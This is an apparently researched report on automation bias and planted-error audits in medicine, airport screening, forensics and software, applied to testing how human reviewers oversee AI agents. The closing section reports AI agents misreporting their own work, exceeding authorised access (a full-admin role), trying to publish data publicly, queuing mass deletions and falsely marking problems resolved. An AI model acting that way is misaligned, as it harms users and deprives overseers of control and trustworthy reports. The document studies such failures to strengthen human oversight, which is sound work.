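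Screening that finds more cancers may be finding some that would never have caused harm, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. Screening caught 81% of cancers with AI and 74% without it. Detection improved with radiologists still involved, so computer aids can do more than reassure. But the trial changed the software, the marks and the assignment of radiologists at the same time, so it cannot show how much the display contributed.

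An aid can also raise the overall catch rate while making its own errors harder to catch. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten experienced readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median catch rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

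Eye-tracking showed only a small change in how readers looked at these images, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Readers' median false-alarm rate for healthy women whose images the AI had falsely marked also fell, from 79% to 61%. Because readers recalled fewer women both with and without cancer, part of the lower catch rate may reflect greater caution about recalls in the second session. One drawback of adding prompts as a remedy is longer reading time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports median reading times of 25 seconds for images with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

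### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. A person may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, like the readers of the 14 missed cancers, or may accept a wrong suggestion. Researchers can test for the second kind by planting errors in an aid's advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

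| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. Part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from incorrect ones, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

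Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include a baseline. They gave 457 hospital clinicians short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, 73.0% of the diagnoses were correct. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

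Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, although the heatmaps should have exposed the bias. The 2.3-point difference between them and the clinicians who saw no heatmap was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a modest benefit remains possible. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over, whose heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. To notice the bias, clinicians had to know what the heatmap meant and also recognise that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

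Heatmaps appeared much more useful in an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Pesapane and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, at least a month apart. They made 30% of the AI's recommendations plausible but wrong by moving them one category. When readers saw the AI's advice first, it led them into error in 36.1% of the altered cases. With heatmaps, this fell to 17.8%. But the heatmap condition came last, after readers had already seen the same mammograms twice. With so few readers and a fixed order, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement the heatmaps caused.

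It does cast doubt on the common remedy of having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In other cases, readers formed a view before seeing the AI's advice, but they still changed a correct reading to follow wrong advice in 33.9% of altered cases, almost as often as when the advice came first. An agent reviewer who writes down a first impression might likewise abandon it when a receipt contradicts it.

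People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as AI. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Telling reviewers that a summary comes from an AI may therefore do little to make them check it.

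### Trials with language models

A language model can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

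Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, the drop in the other three cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. Around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average includes people who may never have seen the bad advice. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it shows that trained physicians were still vulnerable, but not whether training reduced the harm.

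Results are better when researchers don't plant errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that diagnosis improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the physician. The physician and the AI together did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of the three trials, so the physicians may have added little checking of their own.

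A trial in lung pathology helps explain how an aid can be valuable even if people seldom reject its errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI. In 477 of them, the pathologist had been wrong without AI and was right with it. The AI was wrong in only 120 cases. Pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those, so they avoided the AI's error at most 27 times (22.5%). But in 81 of the 93 they had also been wrong without AI, so following it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times.

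For patients, the 477 corrections far outweigh the 12 new errors. That benefit depends on the AI being wrong in only 2.3% of cases and on the errors being similarly harmful. An agent with the same error rate could do far more damage if one of its mistakes deleted a company's records. For such an agent, the 22.5% would matter more than the overall improvement.

### Explanations and citations

Language models can explain themselves in words, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. The researchers left the model's own errors in place.

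| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format significantly improved on working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when the model was wrong. The table gives limited support for that, because radiologists rejected far more wrong diagnoses with this format than with the list, but no more than with the nearly bare answer. They also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The format had no significant advantage when the researchers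 looked only at cases where the formats were equally right or wrong, but it kept its advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right.

The list is the clearest warning for designers of oversight interfaces. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete and keep people from considering a sixth. The list still looks balanced because it offers alternatives, and it resembles the way doctors are taught to think. Participants rated the formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in performance. An agent that lists the risks it has considered could narrow a reviewer's attention in the same way.

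Citations carry a similar risk. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered on their own, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers had not planted the AI's errors.

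The averages don't separate out the cases in which a physician was right and the AI was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 times out of 25 (92%) if they thought that none of the passages supported the AI, but only 8 times out of 23 (35%) if they thought that at least one did. Apparent support also helped physicians accept good advice. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, 77% switched if they saw support and 34% if they did not.

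These figures come from few cases, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already leaned toward the AI's answer may have been more inclined to see support for it, so the rating may partly result from the decision it seems to explain. Still, the physicians had opened and judged the evidence, whereas some reviewers in the earlier study of web agents were reassured by source links they had not followed. Chanda and colleagues also point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

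The evidence on explanations is therefore mixed, and the format matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that also found no significant accuracy gain from explanations. AI predictions alone raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%.

### Confidence and reliance

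Few of these experiments report confidence separately for correct and incorrect decisions, so they rarely show how many errors were high-confidence misses. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did examine how confidence relates to reliance. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Overall performance improved with the AI, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

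For numerical judgements like these, researchers often measure reliance by the weight of advice:

W = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a W of 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. W doesn't measure whether moving toward the advice was wise, which depends on the correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Its influence grew when experts were short of time.

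Experts who were more confident while working alone relied less on the AI, but when the AI was present, higher confidence was associated with more reliance. A high rating may therefore reflect a reviewer's own skill when they work alone and confidence gained from the AI when they use it. These findings are correlational, and experts may also have felt more confident simply because the AI agreed with them.

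*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) comes closer to showing how clinicians' confidence can come from trust in an AI. Radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise both their rating and their confidence. They gave varied reasons for changing a rating, such as having overlooked a finding. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper describes this as possible "passive reassurance". Testers could look for the same pattern by asking reviewers why their confidence changed after reading an agent's summary.

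Doctors can also underrate a display that works. Wolfe describes a pilot study in which radiologists rated the quality of brain scans made with simulated lower doses of radiation. Their ratings declined steadily as the dose fell, but they still detected strokes well on images they had called unacceptable.

A correct judgement may not lead to a correct action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents saw breast images with wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

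### Alert redesigns that helped

Computerised ordering as a whole appears to prevent harm, despite the high override rates. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (2014) pooled six studies that measured injuries from medication errors and found that hospitals had about half as many of these injuries with computerised orders as with paper orders (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Alerts may account for only part of the reduction, because most of the studies in the review compared a hospital before and after the change, and computers also eliminate illegible handwriting.

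Trials of particular designs more often measure what doctors do than what happens to patients. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction database. One ranked its alerts by severity and treated each level differently, while the other showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software did not let doctors override those, so the 100% is not evidence of better judgement.

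Blocking an order can delay treatment that a patient needs. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to an alert that was very difficult to override or to a control group (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). The alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for drugs they needed.

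The more successful designs reserve the strongest interruption for the most serious dangers, and the genetic alerts also used facts about the individual patient. The faulty alerts described earlier appeared at the wrong moment, relied on the wrong diagnosis or gave clinicians nothing to do. An agent's approval prompt could follow the better examples by appearing only for actions that are hard to undo and by naming the files or people affected. Testers would have to plant acceptable actions that look dangerous alongside the bad ones, because a prompt that blocks too much can also cause harm.

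## Audits that plant errors in real or simulated work

Hospitals use simulated medication orders mainly to test software. Airports, medical journals, radiotherapy clinics and forensic laboratories have planted errors to test people, sometimes during their ordinary work. These audits give catch rates for experienced reviewers and show how planting errors can change reviewers' behaviour.

### Threat images in airport screening

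Airport security screeners look for weapons and explosives in X-ray images of passengers' belongings. They often spend only about six seconds on each search, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). Real bombs almost never appear, so airports cannot judge screeners by the bombs they find. Many countries therefore require a system called Threat Image Projection (TIP).

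TIP uses a library of X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs. As a real bag goes through the machine, the software selects a stored threat, sets its position and angle, and merges it with the image of the bag. It has to adjust the threat's colour and brightness to suit the objects it overlaps. The screener sees the combined image and clears or rejects the bag as usual. The system records the response, and a screener who spots the threat learns immediately that it was a test.

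The share of these images that a screener detects is the screener's catch rate for planted threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if they fall below a minimum rate.

The catch rate means little if the planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, for example so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Most of the unrealistic images showed trays of loose items. Screeners judged 65% of the tray images unrealistic, compared with 8% of the bag images.

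Screeners at this airport caught 88% of TIP images. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. But even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. It is harder to know whether the realistic-looking images resemble what a determined attacker would do. Screeners seldom see real bombs, so we can't learn this from their ratings.

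TIP is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who score higher on it also do better on a certification test. But a screener worried about retraining could raise their score just by rejecting more bags.

In a covert test, a tester carries a physical imitation of a weapon or bomb through the checkpoint. The machine has to produce a usable image of it, and staff have to find it when they search the bag, so the test covers steps that TIP leaves out. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite a news report of miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. Screeners at the airport with the 88% catch rate missed only 12% of TIP images.

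The gap between the two figures suggests that nobody should read a TIP score as the chance of catching a real bomb. It does not measure how much TIP overstates that chance, because the figures come from different places and a covert tester can hide an object more carefully than TIP's software does. Each covert test takes a person, an object and a trip through the airport, so covert tests produce few results, while TIP can test every screener repeatedly.

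### The prevalence effect

Reviewers miss more bad items when bad items are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by having untrained people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises the result as a fourfold rise in the miss rate when the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. People also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

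A drop in both catches and false alarms suggests a shift in the criterion, meaning that people needed more suspicion before they flagged anything. This shift alone can cause many more misses. For example, a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) misses 16% of bad items and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable ones. If c rises to 0.6 while d′ stays at 2, the reviewer misses 34% and wrongly flags 5%.

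Flagging less when targets are rare is partly sensible. In the earlier formula for the best threshold, β* is proportional to the ratio of acceptable items to bad ones, so it is 99 times as high at 1% prevalence as at 50%. Raising the threshold that much would be right if people started from the best threshold and the harm from each type of error stayed the same. But a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search, and people seem to flag less when targets are rare even if the harm from a miss should keep their threshold low.

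Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe describes an experiment with Evans and Birdwell in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also added these 100 cases to the hospital's ordinary work, spread over many months so that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, more than double their miss rate when half the cases had cancer. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may account for perhaps half of the errors in breast screening.

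People may miss rare targets for reasons other than a strict criterion. Chen and Howe note that studies disagree on whether sensitivity also falls, and people may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Asking reviewers to flag more readily might correct a strict criterion, but it would do little for reviewers whose attention has wandered.

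Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory, including making people wait before answering and showing them the picture in two halves. Using eye-tracking to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. An oversight interface that marks unread parts of a trace could fail in the same way. Evidence on using two searchers is mixed.

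### Planted items change what they measure

TIP shows screeners threats more often, so it may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. Each student judged 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. In another session, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each of these. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays in that session.

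A second experiment showed that this benefit can be narrow. Students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the added displays. The more often a letter was planted, the more students improved at finding it. When all the added targets were Ts, for example, students got better at finding Ts in the ordinary displays but no better at finding Os.

Eye-tracking helped explain why. In an experiment where 80% of the added targets were one letter and 20% the other, the overall catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Students looked first at items that resembled the more frequently added letter, but they did not examine more items before giving up. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

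Becker and colleagues think the added displays improved sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were so rare, at most about 2%, that a small change in criterion would have been hard to see. Chen and Howe did find a change in criterion when they used artificial images that resembled tumours. They added targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%, and compared this method with having two people read every image. Catches and false alarms both increased, while sensitivity stayed about the same. They had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but advised against one after seeing the results.

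Planting errors can make an audit overstate an oversight tool's catch rate in unaudited work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is bad, and testers plant another 10 per 1,000. Reviewers see 11 times as many bad actions and may become more suspicious or more attentive. If the planting stops, the catch rate will probably fall. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a short burst of frequent targets fades over a few dozen trials.

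Reviewers' performance relative to one another may change less with prevalence than their absolute rates do. Peltier and Becker had 141 people search the same kind of display at 50% and at 10% prevalence. Average accuracy, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.56 at the higher prevalence and 0.40 at the lower, but people who did well in one condition tended to do well in the other (r = 0.67). A short test with many planted actions could therefore help identify the stronger reviewers, but it could also overstate what any of them would catch in a normal week.

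### Planted errors in manuscripts and treatment plans

Expert reviewers who have plenty of time also miss planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%.

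A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more, so the count may understate how many reviewers would have stopped a bad paper. But this doesn't explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. The most commonly reported error was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which should cast doubt on a whole trial, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported it.

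The same trial tested training. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two trained groups then found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. Six months later, the advantage had disappeared. Reviewers overall found an average of 3.0 major errors in the third paper, so the trained reviewers had not obviously become worse. That paper may have been easier, or the control group may have improved with practice.

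Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research, concludes from the available trials that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods. But complete reporting is a different outcome from error detection. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a paper on radiotherapy plans that software generates automatically, cites earlier research in which checklists did help people find errors.

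Before a cancer patient receives radiotherapy, a medical physicist checks the treatment plan, which specifies the dose and where the beams should go. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, measured how well this check works. They chose 17 errors that had scored highest for frequency and severity in incident records, and put them into six mock patient charts. Eight physicists reviewed the charts as they would for real patients and caught the errors in 67% of reviews (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). The average conceals large differences:

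| Planted error | Share of reviews that caught it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beam centre in the reference X-ray image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance check | 85% | 58–96% |
| Wrong beam centre in the planning software | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT scan | 0% | 0–39% |

Two of these errors concern the beam centre, yet physicists caught one far more often than the other. A clinic that saw only the 67% figure would not know that its reviewers might miss a plan based on the wrong scan.

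Some radiotherapy software now uses AI to outline organs and draw up plans, which makes the physicist's task similar to reviewing an agent's work. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors in one such system, the Radiation Planning Assistant. They told participants they were evaluating the system's usability and did not mention errors. Four trainee doctors checking prescriptions caught six of eight planted errors. The trainees complained that the screen packed too much into a list, so the researchers reorganised it, and five new trainees caught all ten planted errors.

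The redesign apparently raised the catch rate, while trainees' average confidence stayed at about 4.2 out of 5. The groups were tiny, and the difference in catch rate amounts to two errors. In the first group, the two trainees who missed an error rated their confidence at 4 and 5, and the two who caught everything both rated theirs at 4. The ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have asked for them after revealing the errors.

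In the same tests, one radiation therapist pointed out every error aloud but, distracted by the surroundings, approved all the scans anyway. In a separate step, all the physicists overlooked a tumour outline with missing slices, and the developers concluded that they could not rely on that step to catch bad outlines.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested a newer version of the software. Five physicists reviewed 20 prostate cancer plans, five of which contained planted errors. They caught most of the wrong prescriptions without questioning a correct one. They did much worse with the safety margin, the extra area around a tumour that allows for movement. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but also objected to 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct margins.

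Two of these three physicists measured the margins by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions. The third recreated them in other software, which can draw margins slightly differently.

The researchers also tried to make the errors easier to see. In half of the plans, they added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the name of the treated area, which nearly gave away the answer. The labels didn't help, perhaps because nobody expected to find that information in a name. Adding a reference outline for comparison didn't help either. The percentages are rough because the study included only five physicists from one institution, but they give designers reason to doubt that reviewers will use any evidence on the screen.

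### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have long taken proficiency tests, in which analysts examine samples for which the testers already know the correct results. Analysts know when they are taking an open test, but in a blind test the testers disguise the sample as an ordinary case.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study of clinical laboratories by the US Centers for Disease Control. Most had perfect scores on open tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on blind ones. For open tests, laboratories had given the samples to their most experienced staff, analysed them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory. *Blind testing in firearms* adds that open tests differ from routine work in their packaging and paperwork.

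The browser experiments erred the other way, probably because participants had little at stake, whereas a clinical laboratory that failed an official test could lose its standing. An audit of agent reviewers could err in either direction, depending on how the reviewers think their results will be used.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has one of the best-documented blind programmes. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the center's quality division submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields from drug analysis to fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Because the samples pass through the whole laboratory, they can also expose mistakes in labelling, storage and paperwork, which a test of an analyst's skill alone would miss.

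Without an independent check of the planted samples, it is difficult to tell an analyst's error from a tester's. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the laboratory's analysts correctly found no alcohol in any of 89 negative samples. But for samples with a target of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, they reported values from 0.073 to 0.078. The targets were theoretical, so the samples may have contained slightly less alcohol than intended.

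Blind tests also accumulate slowly. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, describes 51 blind firearms cases from Houston between 2015 and 2021. Even if examiners had made no errors in 51 independent tests, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for their error rate would still be nearly 6%.

### Error seeding in software

Software engineers have also used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method in the early 1970s, and it became known as error seeding. It resembles the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing marked fish and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

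Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 12 of them along with 30 natural faults. The testers found 60% of the planted faults. If they also found 60% of the natural ones, the program had 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50, natural faults, and 20 remain. With S for the planted faults, s for the planted faults found and n for the natural faults found, the estimated number of natural faults is:

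N = n × S ÷ s

The calculation depends on both kinds of fault being equally easy to find. Engineers tend to plant faults they can easily think of, such as a reversed comparison, while natural faults may involve a misunderstanding of what the program should do. The table shows how many faults would really remain if testers found natural faults at different rates, when they have still found 12 planted and 30 natural ones:

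| Share of natural faults found | Natural faults in total | Natural faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 60%, the same as planted faults | 50 | 20 |
| 30%, half the rate for planted faults | 100 | 70 |

The formula gives 20 remaining faults in every case because it uses only the counts. When planted faults are twice as easy to find as natural ones, the program contains twice as many natural faults as the formula's estimate, so 70 remain in this example.

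Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. Catching 12 of 20 planted faults is compatible with a true catch rate of about 39% to 78%, which would put the number of natural faults between about 38 and 78. Planting more faults narrows that range, but it doesn't correct the error that comes from planting faults that are too easy to catch.

The same arithmetic could in principle estimate how many of an agent's bad actions reviewers miss, if testers plant bad actions during live review. The radiotherapy audit shows how much the estimate would depend on which errors are planted. If a clinic planted only wrong beam centres in the reference image, its catch rate of 93% would suggest that almost no errors get through. If it planted only wrong CT scans, physicists might catch none, and the formula would divide by zero. The estimate is more credible when made for one type of error at a time, and it doesn't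 cover types that nobody planted.

### Recognisable plants, learned libraries and staff reactions

Small details can give a planted item away. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a Dutch police laboratory that mixed 21 blind tests with 779 real firearms cases. Examiners recognised three of the tests because each request included cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which seldom happened in real cases. The cartridge cases themselves had not made them suspicious. In an agent's trace, an odd file name might reveal a planted error, as might a bad action that always comes at the same point in a session.

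Houston limits such clues by having a separate division handle contact with the police, so analysts cannot simply ask an investigator about a case. This also shields them from irrelevant information, such as a suspect's confession, that might bias their conclusions.

Recognisable planted errors can inflate a score and also draw reviewers' attention away from real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start to look for the visual flaws of TIP images instead of weapons. Similarly, a reviewer who learned to spot a tester's writing style could catch all the planted errors but miss all the real ones.

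Even a perfectly realistic item becomes familiar if testers reuse it. At the airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues worked, the system showed each stored threat an average of 376 times in a year, across all screeners. Donnelly and colleagues describe an experiment by McCarley and others in which practice made people much better at identifying threats in X-rays, but some of the improvement applied only to the images they had practised on. A rising TIP score could therefore partly reflect screeners' familiarity with the stored images.

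Reviewers may also overlook something obvious if it is unlike anything they are searching for. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla into chest scans that radiologists were searching for signs of lung cancer, and only 4 of the 24 radiologists reported it. An audit that plants only password leaks and file deletions could leave reviewers equally unprepared for a new kind of failure.

Staff usually know that planted items exist. Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced publicly that it had started blind tests, and US forensic standards advisers recommend telling analysts that their cases will include tests, but not which cases are tests. This keeps the tests realistic without deceiving anyone about the programme, although knowing about the tests may make people more careful.

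There is less evidence on how staff feel about these programmes. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to find TIP more motivating if its images look realistic, because they would then accept the score as fair, but they did not test this. The Dutch researchers valued blind cases because they give examiners feedback that real cases rarely provide. Medical physicists also use planted errors for practice, and AAPM's *Simulated error training for the physics plan and chart review* (2024) recommends them where serious errors are too rare for people to learn from experience. Such feedback may help staff accept planted errors, but it also teaches them what the testers tend to plant.

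## Building a set of planted bad actions

In airports, clinics and laboratories, catch rates depended heavily on which errors the testers had planted. A team testing an oversight interface should therefore choose its planted bad actions carefully and finish the set before any reviewer sees it.

### Listing the harms

The first step is to list the harms that the interface should expose. Five categories cover most of them: a wrong result, an action beyond what the user authorised, data sent to the wrong place, a destructive change, and a false report of work done.

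Testers should look for cases in incident records and users' complaints, because memory is a poor source. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 users and asked them to describe a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 types on the researchers' list. When participants read examples, every type was familiar to at least one of them.

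Planted actions can also come from records of real sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misreported its own work in 23%, written faulty code in 18% and gone beyond the task in 10%. Some episodes fell into more than one group. Anthropic has also described three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, which appear in the middle rows of the table.

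| Category | Reported example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | A developer wanted separate numbered pages, and the agent built one page that scrolls endlessly | Tang and colleagues |
| Action beyond what the user authorised | An agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control | Anthropic |
| Data sent to the wrong place | After an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site | Anthropic |
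| Destructive change | An agent queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors | Anthropic |
| False report of work done | A support agent marked customers' problems as resolved before the customers had confirmed it | Mittal and colleagues |

These records are a good source of cases but a poor guide to how many of each kind to plant. The coding sessions include only failures that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat, so an unnoticed deletion would be missing. Online complaints are a poor guide too, since Mittal and colleagues found almost no relation between how often Reddit users reported a type of failure and how many of the 73 participants had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). Testers should set the proportions by how much harm each category could do, and include serious harms that have not yet happened to them.

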